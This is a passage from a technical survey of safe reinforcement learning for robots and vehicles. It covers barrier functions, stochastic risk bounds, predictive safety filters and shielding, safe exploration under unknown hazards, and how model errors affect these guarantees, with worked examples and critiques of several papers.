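Calculating minimal risks and risk budgets requires covering every state, and for a vehicle with continuous position and speed the grid of states soon becomes too large. Control engineers can instead look for a barrier function, whose values certify a whole region at once, or check only the current state by confirming before each action that the machine could still stop safely afterwards. Both methods can keep a machine safe forever if moves are certain, but if moves are random, a barrier function usually gives a risk bound that grows with the horizon, and a disturbance can make the planned stop fail.

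### A score that must not fall too fast

For the car heading towards a brick wall, the distance to the wall is a poor safety score because it ignores speed. A better score is

m(s) = distance to the wall − braking distance at the current speed

At 100 km/h the braking distance is about 39 metres, so the score is 21 when the car is 60 metres away and −38 when it is one metre away. Full braking reduces the remaining distance and the braking distance by the same amount, so the score stays constant while the car slows down. A driver whose score is zero or more can therefore always keep it there, and doing so keeps the car out of dead ends.

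Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, give the general condition. The function m is a control barrier function if, for some α between 0 and 1, every state has an action that leads to a state s′ with

m(s′) ≥ α · m(s)

With α = 0.9, the car's score of 21 can fall no lower than 18.9 after one step, 17.0 after two and 7.3 after ten. It never becomes negative, because each step removes at most a tenth of what is left. With α = 0, the car only has to keep its score nonnegative. A larger α makes it slow down earlier.

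A designer can use this condition as a safety filter. At each step, a program checks the action that the learned policy proposes, keeps it if it satisfies the inequality, and otherwise replaces it with the closest action that does. The guarantee covers the moments when the program acts, not the time between them.

### From a score to a limit on risk

When moves are random, it is easier to score danger than safety. Let B(s) be a function that is never negative and is at least 1 on every unsafe state. Suppose that from every safe state the average value of B one step later is at most B(s) + c. Then

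Pr( unsafe within T steps ) ≤ B(s₀) + cT

Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, obtain this as a special case of a theorem by Kushner. It follows from Ville's inequality. Suppose a gambler starts with £1, plays games whose odds never favour her, can't go into debt, and stops if she reaches £20. Her average holding never rises above £1, so her chance of reaching £20 is at most one in 20. In general, if a quantity W starts at W₀, is never negative, and has an average next value that is never above its present value, the chance that W ever reaches a level λ is at most W₀/λ.

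B itself doesn't qualify, because its average may rise by c at each step. The proof therefore adds a reserve that covers all the future rises in advance:

W_k = B(s_k) + c · (T − k)

At each step the reserve shrinks by c, which cancels the largest average rise in B. If the agent becomes unsafe at step k, then B is at least 1, so W is too. Ville's inequality with λ = 1 limits the chance of this to W₀, which is B(s₀) + cT. (The proof stops the process at the first unsafe state, so B may do anything afterwards.)

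If the starting value is 0.01 and c = 0.0005, the risk over 100 steps is at most

0.01 + 0.0005 × 100 = 0.06

After 1,980 steps the bound reaches 1 and is no longer informative. Santoyo and colleagues also prove a sharper bound for controllers that push the danger score down while noise pushes it up. If the average next value is at most 0.9995 · B(s) + 0.0005, the risk is at most 1 − 0.99 × 0.9995^T. For 100 steps this is 0.058, only slightly better than the simpler bound, but for 2,000 steps it is 0.64, which is still informative.

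### Choosing the danger score

The simplest danger score is 1 on unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. Then c is the highest one-step risk in any safe state, and the theorem reduces to a union bound that adds this risk at every step. A score that rises gradually towards the edge of the safe region usually gives a tighter bound, because a step near the edge then changes the score less.

Laurenti and Lahijanian compared several choices on their example, in which a number must stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps under normally distributed noise.

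| Danger score | Guaranteed probability of staying safe |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 |
| polynomial of degree 2 | 0.001 |
| polynomial of degree 4 | 0.8275 |
| polynomial of degree 12 or 16 | 0.8386 |
| neural network | 0.802 |
| true probability | 0.9884 |

The 0-or-1 score fails because a number at the edge has a 50% chance of leaving at the next step, so c is 0.5 and the bound on the risk is 5. The best polynomial gives a bound of 16%, while the true risk is 1.2%, and raising the degree from 12 to 16 didn't help. Much of this gap comes from c, which has to hold for the worst safe state even if the number is rarely there. Dividing the range into 100 regions, as in the section on minimal risk, guaranteed a 0.975 probability of staying safe, which is a risk of at most 2.5%.

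If c = 0, the bound doesn't depend on T, so it holds forever. But most systems with unbounded noise and a bounded safe region are certain to leave that region eventually, as the temperature in the heated room does. Any function with c = 0 must then have a starting value of at least 1, which makes the bound useless.

### Bounds for a capped margin

Cosner and colleagues (2023) state their bound for the margin m instead of a danger score. They assume that m never exceeds some number M, that disturbances are independent and follow one distribution, and that the average next margin is at least α · m(s) + e in every state, where α is strictly between 0 and 1 and e is at most M(1 − α). If e is zero or positive, the risk over T steps is at most

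1 − (m₀/M) · (α + e/M)^T

where m₀ is the starting margin. If e is negative, it is at most

1 − (m₀/M) · α^T + (|e|/M) · (1 − α^T)/(1 − α)

The noise may be unbounded. The full theorem also covers the chance that the margin falls below a chosen negative level, which is useful if small violations do little harm.

A controller can easily break the assumption about the average by calculating the margin at the average next state, as many do. By Jensen's inequality, that margin can be higher than the average margin. If m = 1 − x² and the noise in x has variance σ², the average margin is lower by σ². Cosner and colleagues (2023) correct for this difference by making the controller aim for a slightly higher margin.

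They tested the method in four simulations. In one, a controller had to keep an inverted pendulum within 30 degrees of upright for one second, or 100 steps. Their settings give an α of about 0.9963 and an e of 0, so the bound on the probability of a violation is 31% even when the pendulum starts upright and at rest. They ran 500 trials from each of many starting positions and describe the theoretical bounds as conservative. In another simulation, a point mass had to stay inside a square while its nominal controller pushed it towards a wall. Over 500 trials, the controller that allowed for noise had fewer and smaller violations than one that ignored it. The same was true of a four-legged robot on a path 7 metres long and 1 metre wide, with 50 trials per controller. These results support the correction for noise more than the bound. With the robot's α of 0.99, the bound exceeds 99% after 459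 steps, even from the middle of the path.

### Bounds for limited jumps

A limit on the average margin ignores how widely the margin varies. Cosner and colleagues (2024) use this information through Freedman's inequality. They no longer need the cap M, but they need two other limits. At each step the margin may fall at most J below its expected value, and its variance, given the past, may be at most σ². Let R be the part of the starting margin that the average decline can't use up:

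- R = α^T · m₀ if the average next margin is at least α · m(s)
- R = m₀ − cT if the average margin falls by at most c per step

With a = R/J and v = σ²T/J², the risk over T steps is at most

( v / (a + v) )^(a + v) · e^a

where e is now the base of natural logarithms. Under the same conditions on the average, the bound from Ville's inequality is 1 − R/M.

Suppose a rover drives along the rim of a crater with a margin of 5 metres, and its steering keeps the expected margin from falling. The change in margin at each step has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and can fall at most 1 metre below its expected value. The margin never exceeds 10 metres. Over 100 steps, Ville's inequality limits the risk of losing the whole margin to 50%, and Freedman's limits it to 0.3%. Freedman's bound is much lower because the random changes over 100 steps have a combined standard deviation of only 1 metre, so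 losing all 5 is very unlikely. A worst-case analysis couldn't certify more than five steps.

The advantage disappears if the noise is large. With a standard deviation of 1 metre, Freedman's inequality gives a bound of 88%, while Ville's still gives 50%. Cosner and colleagues (2024) prove that the Freedman-based bound is at least as tight as Ville's whenever R · J ≥ σ²T and R ≤ M − 2.6 · J. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

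The choice of bound also depends on the kind of noise and score. A score such as distance from an obstacle has no upper limit, so the Ville bound doesn't apply to it directly, but the Freedman bound does. Normal noise usually rules out the Freedman bound but not the Ville bound, because it puts no limit on how far the margin can fall in one step.

One simulation in the 2024 paper tracks a number that shrinks by 1% per step and then receives a random push of at most 1, with a standard deviation of at most one third. Starting from 0, worst-case reasoning shows only that the number stays above −63.4 for 100 steps. The paper's bound, which has a slightly tighter form for shrinking systems, limits the chance of falling below −30 to at most 0.04%. This bound is still very cautious, because the number's standard deviation after 100 steps is at most 2.2. The researchers also simulated 5,000 walks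 of a two-legged robot around a circular obstacle, using distance as the margin.

### Keeping a way to stop

The alternative to a barrier function is to carry a backup plan. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, combines a learned policy with a backup policy that tries to bring the robot to a safe resting state, such as a walking robot standing still. Before each action, a program does the following:

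1. It predicts the state that the learned policy's action would lead to.
2. It simulates the backup policy from that state for up to N steps.
3. It allows the action if the simulated robot reaches a resting state safely. Otherwise the robot takes the backup policy's action now.

This resembles SafeMDP's return path, except that the program computes the way back while the robot is running. A state is recoverable if the backup policy can bring the robot safely to rest from it within N steps. If the robot starts in a recoverable state and the outcome of each move is certain, it stays in recoverable states forever. This is because a learned action is allowed only if it leads to a recoverable state, and a backup action leads to one since it is the next step of a plan that brings the robot safely to rest.

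Bastani tested the shield on a simulated cart that had to move right while balancing a pole. The learned policy was trained in 200-step episodes and was safe over that length. Over 1,000 steps, it almost never kept the pole within its limit, while the shielded policy always did. A shield without the recovery policy was equally safe but hardly moved the cart, because it had to keep the system near a resting state. The quality of the backup therefore determines how freely the learned policy can act.

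A predictive safety filter also looks for a backup plan, but it can adjust the proposed action instead of replacing it. In *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018), an optimiser searches at each step for a short sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the learned policy's proposal. The predicted states must all be allowed, and the last must be in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the machine safe from then on.

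### Why the next plan has to exist

This filter is useful only if the optimiser finds a plan at every step. A method is called recursively feasible if a solution at one step guarantees a solution at the next. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) explains how a terminal set provides this guarantee when the outcome of each action is certain. Suppose a car plans to take the proposed action and then brake for three steps to a standstill. After the first action, it can still brake for three steps and then stay stopped, so a plan exists for the next step. The same argument applies at every later step.

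This argument fails under random disturbances. If a gust pushes the car two metres further than predicted, the planned three steps of braking may no longer stop it before the wall. The optimiser may then find no other plan that works, and the proof doesn't cover what the car does next.

If disturbances are bounded, the designer can require the plan to be safe for every state in a tube around the predicted path, with the tube wide enough to contain every deviation the disturbances can cause. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) use a robust plan of this kind for linear systems and prove that the constraints hold at all times. The drawback is that the car always leaves room for the worst case.

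Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues keep their filter recursively feasible even if the noise is unbounded, but with a weaker guarantee. They require the state to be allowed with probability at least p at each time k separately. With p = 0.99, the union bound on the risk over 100 steps is 100%. The guarantee covers every future step, but it doesn't limit the chance that at least one of them is unsafe. The impossibility result for infinite horizons concerns that chance, so it doesn't conflict with this guarantee.

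In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) aim to ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system stays safe at every time step. The system has no random transitions, but its dynamics are partly unknown, and a Gaussian process estimates the unknown part. The method surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid that contains the true state if the estimate is right, and requires a return path to a safe region. As with SafeMDP, δ is the probability that the confidence bounds fail.

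### Testing the backup plan by simulation

*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) covers random transitions. It assumes the designer knows the dynamics and the distribution of the disturbances. A program simulates the backup controller many times and draws a box around the states reached at each step. The program allows an action only if all the boxes lie in the safe region and the last lies in a set where another controller can hold the robot steady.

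The number of simulations determines how much the boxes can be trusted. To miss at most a share ε of outcomes at one step, with confidence 1 − δ, the paper requires

N ≥ ( n · ln(2eN/n) + ln(4/δ) ) / ε²

where n is the number of state variables. For four variables, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, this is about 80 million simulations. A more direct argument needs far fewer. A four-dimensional box has eight faces, and it misses at most 0.1% of outcomes if the simulations include one of the most extreme 0.0125% in each of the eight directions. About 53,500 simulations achieve this with 99% confidence. Either way, the errors add up over the steps of the plan.

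The main theorem covers one step. If the robot can recover with high probability now, then with high confidence it can still do so after the next action. Li and Bastani call the lack of an infinite-horizon guarantee a key shortcoming and explain that a large disturbance could arrive at any step. The proof also has a gap, because the theorem concerns the state after the disturbance, while the proof establishes recoverability only for the predicted state, averaged over the disturbance to come. The state the robot actually reaches may be worse than average.

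Their experiments tested the shield on a cart with a pole and two kinds of moving particle, with 50 scenarios and three random seeds for each task. The shield kept the system safe in every run, but 150 safe runs on a task are compatible with a failure risk of up to 2% per run, at 95% confidence. The learned policies alone were frequently unsafe, and a shield that ignored the disturbances did only slightly better. In the hardest task, the robot reached its goal about 20% less often with the shield than without one.

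These runs also didn't meet the theorem's conditions. To save time, the researchers calculated the boxes once, from a single starting state, and reused them everywhere. They ran 1,500 simulations, for which their formula gives an ε of about 0.16, so the bound is uninformative for any plan that covers seven or more time points. They also estimated the final holding set from samples without proving that the robot stays in it. However, the disturbances in all three tasks were bounded, so the argument that rules out an infinite-horizon guarantee doesn't apply.

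### Recovery and recent filters

A predictive filter can also be prepared for the case where it finds no plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even small deviations from the model can make such a filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem with softened constraints. It always has a solution, which steers the system back towards states where the original filter works. This lets the system recover after a failure, but it doesn't limit the probability of failure.

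Recent filters differ in what they guarantee:

- *Exploiting Differential Flatness for Efficient Learning-based Model Predictive Control* (2026) keeps the next state within its limits with high probability. The filter solves a second-order cone program, a convex problem that computers can solve efficiently, but the constraint covers only one step.
- *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a filter whose action values give a lower bound on the expected time to failure. This is weaker than a limit on risk. A machine that fails at once half the time and otherwise lasts 2,000 steps has an expected time to failure of about 1,000 steps.
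- *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines barrier functions with planning. Its aim is the multi-step requirement itself, which is to stay in the safe set over a finite horizon with probability at least 1 − p.

Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that an agent trained and deployed with a sufficiently permissive filter can earn as much reward in the long run as the best safe policy. The theorem concerns agents that must never fail, so it does not contradict the proof by Heck and colleagues that no ordinary shield can be both safe and fully permissive when the risk limit is above zero.

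### Caution, computation and construction

The methods place the difficulty in different parts of the design:

| Method | Guarantee with random moves | Why it is cautious | What the designer must find | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| barrier function | limit on risk over T steps | one inequality has to cover every safe state | the function, and a controller that satisfies the inequality | one search for an action |
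| robust predictive filter | no violations, if disturbances are bounded | it plans for the worst disturbance | a terminal set and a tube | one search for a plan |
| probabilistic predictive filter | limit on risk at each step separately | it leaves room for likely disturbances | a terminal set and a probabilistic tube | one search for a plan |
| sampled shielding | recoverability for one more step | the boxes must contain every simulated path | a backup controller and a holding set | many simulations, unless calculated in advance |

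Barrier functions need little computation while the machine is running, but finding one can be very hard. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) note in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that there is no systematic way to construct them for general nonlinear systems. If the dynamics are polynomial and the controller is fixed, the method of Santoyo and colleagues searches for a polynomial danger score by requiring certain expressions to be sums of squares, which can't be negative. This problem is convex if one further parameter is fixed, but searching for the controller at the same time makes it non-convex.

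Polynomials also need many more coefficients as the number of state variables grows. A polynomial of degree 12, the lowest degree that gave the best result in Laurenti and Lahijanian's comparison, has 13 coefficients in one variable, 1,820 in four and 18,564 in six. Neural networks can represent complicated danger scores more compactly, but the work of checking that a network satisfies the inequality everywhere grows exponentially with the number of variables.

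Backup plans avoid this search because the program only has to check the machine's current state. They suit machines that can stop safely, such as a car with room to brake or a drone that can hover. If the machine has no safe resting state, the designer has to find another set of states where it can remain, and may again need a barrier function to prove that it stays there under random disturbances.

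## What happens when the hazards are unknown and the transitions random?

SafeMDP can learn where the hazards are because its rover moves deterministically. Shields and risk budgets work with random transitions, but they rely on the designer already knowing the hazards. When the hazards are unknown and the transitions are random, the rover may slide onto ground it has never measured and have no safe way off. Nearly every method for this case uses some prior knowledge to rule that out, and the methods differ mainly in what the designer must know.

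### A known safe action in every state

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) assumes that the agent knows one safe action in every state. Each action has a cost, which must not exceed a threshold τ. The cost is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. The unknown transition probabilities have the same linear form, which makes the model a linear MDP.

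The rover learns about a new action by choosing something between it and the safe one, such as a steering angle close to the safe angle. Suppose τ is 0.5, the safe action costs 0.2, and the new action might cost as much as 1. If the rover goes a fraction α of the way towards the new action, the cost is at most

0.2 · (1 − α) + 1 · α

which is within the threshold if α is at most 0.375. The measurement tells the rover more about the weights, so it may be able to go further next time. This works only if the intermediate actions exist, a condition called star convexity. If the rover has just two actions and knows only one of them to be safe, it may never try the other. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (2025) takes up feature sets without this property.

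With high probability, the confidence bounds on the costs hold for all states, steps and episodes at once, and then every action the agent takes is safe. As with SafeMDP, checking single actions therefore protects the whole run. This works because the model assumes a known safe action in every state, which rules out dead ends like the icy slope in the earlier examples, where every action led to the pit. The rover can act safely in whatever state it reaches, so it needs the transition probabilities only to earn reward.

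Amani and colleagues also bound the regret, the total reward the agent loses over K episodes compared with the best safe policy. Apart from constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

d^(3/2) · T³ · √K / (τ − τ₀)

where d is the number of features, T the number of steps per episode, and τ₀ the highest cost of any known safe action. The average loss per episode shrinks as 1/√K, but it is large if the known actions are themselves close to the threshold.

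A second version of the algorithm chooses actions at random and doesn't need star convexity. Its guarantee is weaker, because only the average cost over the agent's random choice has to be within the threshold. With τ = 0.5, for example, the agent may choose with equal probability between an action with cost 1 and an action with cost 0.

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) replaces measured costs with yes-or-no safety labels from a person, who answers questions between episodes. Its algorithm, SABRE, needs a policy that the designer knows is always safe, and a family of candidate safety rules that includes the true one. Suppose slopes below some unknown angle are safe. If the person has labelled 20 degrees safe and 28 degrees unsafe, every cut-off in between is still possible. The rover may then climb slopes of up to 20 degrees. At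 a slope of 24 degrees, it takes the safe policy's action and asks about the slope after the episode.

SABRE rewards the agent for visiting states where the remaining rules disagree, so that it collects useful questions. The agent is guaranteed never to take an unsafe action if the labels are right and the family contains the true rule. The final policy is close to the best safe one with high probability. In a small simulated task, the agent took no unsafe actions in 7,000 episodes and needed labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered.

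### When some states have no safe action

*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) allows dead ends. Costs depend on the next state as well as on the action. An action is unsafe if any possible next state would put the cost over the threshold, and a state is unsafe if all its actions are unsafe.

The designer has to list the next states that each action can lead to, but not their probabilities. Shi and colleagues explain that the agent needs this list because it may never try the best action if it wrongly believes that action can lead to an unsafe state, and it may end up in an unsafe state if it overlooks that possibility. The designer also needs a safe initial plan that covers every state it might lead to.

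The algorithm works backwards from the last step, as in the construction of a classical shield, but with upper bounds on the unknown costs. It allows an action only if

- the upper bound is within the threshold for every possible next state, and
- every possible next state has an allowed action at the next step.

With high probability, every step of every episode is then safe. This caution could keep the agent from finding good routes, so the algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of routes whose costs are still uncertain.

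The regret bound has the same form as that of Amani and colleagues, so dead ends don't make it grow faster with the number of episodes. But the gap in the denominator, Δ_c, is smaller because it also allows for differences between the possible next states. Shi and colleagues prove that every safe algorithm loses at least T/(24Δ_c²) in total reward on some problem, where T is the number of steps per episode. For 100-step episodes and a gap of 0.05, that is about 1,700, or the most that an agent could earn in 17 episodes.

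They use a different linear model because they argue that in a linear MDP the agent can eventually reach any state from any other, which would make unsafe states unavoidable. This claim is too strong, since any finite MDP is a linear MDP if each state-action pair has its own feature, and many finite MDPs have states that the agent can avoid forever.

Their experiments show that wrongly assuming every state has a safe action can lead to frequent violations. On a simulated 10 by 10 map with rocks and cliffs, the algorithm of Amani and colleagues, which makes this assumption, earned a reward of 54.9 but violated the constraint in 71% of episodes. The new algorithm earned 53.6 with no violations.

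Another of the experiments could not have used the regret theorem's settings. The experiment ran for 10,000 episodes of three steps each, with five features. The theorem requires an initial phase in which the agent only follows the known safe plan, and for a failure probability of 1%, this phase would last at least 28,000 episodes.

### A cautious policy and a margin for the steps ahead

LoBiSaRL ("long-term binary-feedback safe RL"), a 2024 method by Wachi and colleagues, requires neither a safe action in every state nor a list of possible next states. It learns from yes-or-no feedback using the feature-based model described earlier, a generalized linear model. An action's score f is the weighted sum of its m features, and the action is safe with probability μ(f).

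The designer supplies a cautious policy, such as driving slowly at constant speed, and a limit on how far one step can move the agent. If the agent's action differs from the cautious one by a distance x, the next state must be within

d̄ + η · x

of the present one. Under the cautious policy itself, no step moves the agent further than d̄.

This limit has to hold for every possible next state, however unlikely, so LoBiSaRL assumes the worst case for random transitions. If a rover slides by one cell once in a billion steps, the method allows for a slide at every step. It also ignores the direction of movement, so a step away from a crater uses up as much margin as a step towards it. If disturbances are unbounded, no such limit d̄ exists.

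The method also assumes that nearby states have similar features, and that the cautious policy acts similarly in them. Let L_φ and L_♯ be the two Lipschitz constants. When the state moves by some distance, the cautious action changes by at most L_♯ times that distance, and the features by at most L_φ times the combined change in state and action. The weights have length at most √m, so one cautious step can lower the score by at most

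√m · L_φ · (1 + L_♯) · d̄

Call this loss D. To keep the score at or above a level z until step T, an agent that will act cautiously from the next step on needs a present score of at least

z + D · (T − t) + (extra loss from the present action)

The extra loss is proportional to x. Suppose z = 3 and D = 0.05. At the first of 50 steps, a cautious rover needs a score of 5.45, because it must allow for 49 further losses. With 19 steps to go it needs 3.95, and at the last step it needs 3. A bold action uses the same amount of margin whenever the rover takes it, but the rover has the least margin to spare at the beginning.

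The true score is unknown, so the agent uses the higher of two lower bounds:

- One comes from the fitted model, minus an allowance for uncertainty that shrinks as data accumulate.
- The other starts from the score of the cautious action at the beginning of the episode and subtracts the largest possible loss since then. It requires no data, but the designer has to know that initial score.

Before the model has useful data, only the second bound helps. Using it with the margin for future steps means allowing, at every step, for the worst case over the entire episode.

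At each step the program takes the allowed action closest to the one the learned policy proposes. Training penalizes the policy for differing greatly from the cautious policy, and the size of the penalty depends on how much margin earlier episodes left. If the fitted model is very uncertain about the state the agent has just reached, the program may find no allowed action. The cautious action still meets the requirement then, because the previous step left enough margin for it, but the published algorithm doesn't include this fallback.

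### Correcting the main theorem

Wachi and colleagues define the one-step condition by μ(z) = 1 − δ, so μ(z) is the probability that an action with score z is safe. Their main theorem then gives the risk from step t to step T as

δ = 1 − (1 − μ(z))^(T−t)

This formula can't be right, because if each action is safe with probability 0.999 and 49 steps remain, it gives a chance of staying safe of 0.001^49, which is practically zero. To get a risk of 5%, a designer would have to set μ(z) to about 0.001 and so accept actions that are almost certain to be unsafe.

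The appendix contains the same mistake. Its proof establishes that every score from t to T is at least z, but then takes the probability of a safe outcome to be at least 1 − μ(z), although the paper's first assumption makes it at least μ(z). The exponent is also one too small, because there are T − t + 1 steps from t to T. As printed, the theorem would make the last action certain to be safe. With both corrections, the rest of the proof gives

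δ = 1 − μ(z)^(T−t+1)

This holds if the model's confidence interval is correct, which has probability at least 1 − Δ. Since the method uses the worst-case transition, δ comes entirely from the chance that a high-scoring action is unsafe.

For 95% safety over 50 steps, μ(z) has to be 0.95^(1/50), or about 0.999. With the logistic function, this means a score of 6.88. But the paper limits feature vectors to length 1 and the weights to length √m, so no score can exceed √m. The model therefore needs at least 48 features to reach 6.88.

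It needs a higher score to leave a margin for later steps. With 100 features, the highest possible score is 10, which leaves 3.12 for 49 further steps. Each cautious step may then change the feature vector by at most 0.0064. Longer weight vectors raise the highest score, but they raise the possible loss per step in the same proportion, so the limit on the change stays below 1/49, or about 0.02.

Such high scores are also hard to learn, because when almost every action is safe, another "safe" label provides little information. For a logistic model with 48 features and Δ = 0.05, the paper's formula gives an interval so wide that the rover would need about 70 million labels for one cell to determine its score to within 1, unless labels from other cells also narrowed the interval.

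### The grid experiment

Wachi and colleagues tested LoBiSaRL on 100 random 20 by 20 grids. The agent moved in the intended direction 80% of the time, and each episode lasted 50 steps. The researchers generated the reward and safety functions at random, but placed most of the reward far from the start.

| Agent | Reward | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| random | 0.32 ± 0.24 | 23.2 ± 10.3 |
| ignores safety | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 26.8 ± 13.6 |
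| linear safety model | 0.73 ± 0.13 | 18.3 ± 5.7 |
| one-step check | 0.86 ± 0.10 | 3.3 ± 2.2 |
| LoBiSaRL | 0.76 ± 0.12 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The important comparison is between the last two agents, which both use generalized linear models. The one-step agent took several unsafe actions, as one would expect if random moves led it into dead ends. LoBiSaRL avoided unsafe actions but earned 12% less reward. The linear agent follows the approach of Amani and colleagues, but its model doesn't match how the researchers generated the safety function, so its poor record is weak evidence against that approach.

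Even with no failures on 100 grids, the failure risk could be as high as 3% per grid, at 95% confidence. The theorem probably can't explain the result. The agents started with ten labelled samples, which can determine at most ten weights. With ten features, the norm limits keep μ below 0.96, so the corrected theorem could guarantee at most a 13% chance of 50 safe steps. The experiment is better evidence that a margin for future steps is useful than that the guarantee applies in practice.

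### An emergency stop

MASE (Wachi et al., 2023) removes dead ends with the emergency stop described at the beginning, which returns the agent to its starting state from anywhere and is in effect another known safe action. The method works with any cost model that has a valid error bound Γ. At each step, the agent may take only actions whose estimated cost plus Γ is within the limit. If no action qualifies, the agent uses the emergency stop before it can violate the constraint.

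The agent also receives a penalty for the action that brought it there, equal to a constant c divided by the smallest Γ of any action in the new state. With c = 1, the penalty is 2 when that Γ is 0.5 and 100 once it has fallen to 0.01. The penalty is small at first because early stops are often false alarms and should do little to discourage the agent. Later stops are more likely to indicate real danger. As the model improves, the program recalculates old penalties.

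Eventually, the stops need not reduce the agent's reward. Suppose the best safe policy always stays at least ζ below the cost limit, and Γ has fallen to ζ/2 or less everywhere. The estimated cost of each of the policy's actions is then at most ζ/2 too high, and adding Γ raises it by at most another ζ/2, so they all pass the check. Wachi and colleagues prove that, if c is large enough, the best policy with the penalties is then the best safe policy.

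MASE was tested on two simulated navigation tasks that allowed at most 20 unsafe steps per episode. It stayed within this limit in every episode, including during training, while three standard algorithms repeatedly exceeded it. After training, MASE earned less reward than the others.

This is a weak test of the cost model. A step's cost is at most 1, so every action passes the check until the remaining allowance falls below about 1. An agent with an emergency stop could meet the limit without a model by stopping each episode at that point. This experiment also counts up to 20 unsafe steps as "safe", whereas the multi-step requirement allows none.

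### Accepting some risk, or some harm

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) applies a multi-step requirement to whole runs. The agent chooses a controller's settings and the run's length. It may try a combination only if lower confidence bounds put the probability of staying safe throughout at 1 − ε or more, and the probability of ending in a region from which the system can start again at 1 − ξ or more. It tries the permitted run it is least certain about. The method resembles SafeMDP, except that it requires a minimum probability of return instead of a certain way back. It also needs known norm bounds, which designers have no good way to check.

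*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses a cautious policy supplied by the designer as a fallback. Before each action, the program adds up the cost so far, the expected cost of the action, and a pessimistic estimate of what the cautious policy would cost from then on. If the total reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over. The guarantee limits expected cost, which doesn't by itself keep the chance of a violation small.

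*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that some safe policy exists from the starting state. The agent isn't given that policy and can't avoid mistakes while it searches. The paper's algorithm, SVAE, reverses SafeMDP's approach by treating every action as safe until there is evidence that it isn't. It also treats a next state as impossible until the agent has seen it.

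With SVAE, the total amount by which costs exceed the threshold over K episodes grows at most in proportion to √K, apart from logarithmic factors. If every action that breaks the threshold exceeds it by at least some fixed amount, the total grows only as a power of log K.

Zuo and colleagues also calculate how hard it is to recognise an unsafe action. If the action's average cost exceeds the threshold by a gap Δ_c, the difficulty is 1/Δ_c². If its own cost is acceptable but it can lead to a dead end, the difficulty is the total for all the actions in the dead end, divided by the probability of getting there. If the icy slope has four actions, each 0.1 over the threshold, its difficulty is 4 × 1/0.1² = 400. The short cut leads to the slope one time in five, so the short cut's difficulty is 400/0.2 = 2,000.

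For a family of simple tree-shaped problems, any reliable method provably needs a number of trials at least proportional to this difficulty. In 2,000 trials of the short cut, the rover would land on the slope about 400 times. That may be acceptable if each violation means some extra wear on the wheels, but not if a violation can leave the rover in a pit, unable to run more trials.

The methods compare as follows:

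| Method | What the designer knows about transitions | Safety feedback | Protection against dead ends | Unsafe actions during learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amani and colleagues | linear form | noisy costs | safe action in every state | none, with high probability |
| Bennett and colleagues | nothing needed for safety | exact yes-or-no labels | safe policy | none |
| Shi and colleagues | possible next states, linear form | noisy costs | safe starting plan and backward check | none, with high probability |
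| LoBiSaRL | limit on every move | yes-or-no labels | cautious policy and a margin for the steps remaining | limited probability over the rest of the episode |
| MASE | nothing needed for safety | costs, with a valid error bound | emergency stop | none, with high probability |
| Zuo and colleagues | nothing | noisy costs | none | limited total excess cost |

None of these six uses transition probabilities to accept a small risk of reaching a dangerous state. The backward check of Shi and colleagues, for example, does not use how often the rover slides. On the ten-cell strip of sand above a crater, it would reject every cell for a trip of 50 steps, although a rover that starts at the top and drives uphill almost never falls in.

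## How far does a guarantee survive errors in the model?

A guarantee with a risk limit above zero depends on the transition probabilities, which a designer usually has to estimate. If the sand slides 12% of the time instead of the estimated 10%, every minimal risk and risk budget calculated from the model is slightly wrong. These errors add up over a trip, as small risks do.

### From one step to a whole trip

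The usual measure of single-step error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the modeled probability of a slide is 0.10 and the true probability is 0.12, the distance is 0.02.

Suppose the distance is at most ε for every state and action. Imagine a real rover and a model rover that start together and follow the same policy. The true and modelled distributions for the next step overlap by at least 1 − ε, so we can pair their random outcomes to make both rovers land in the same state with at least that probability. While they stay together, they choose the same actions. The chance that they separate within T steps is therefore at most

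1 − (1 − ε)^T ≤ Tε

An event that depends only on those T steps can turn out differently for the two rovers only if they separate. The true risk over T steps is therefore within Tε of the model's figure. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track the overlap in the same way. They point out that the linear bound eventually counts more error than there is probability. With ε = 0.001, the two bounds are:

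| Steps | Tε | 1 − (1 − ε)^T |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.632 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.950 |

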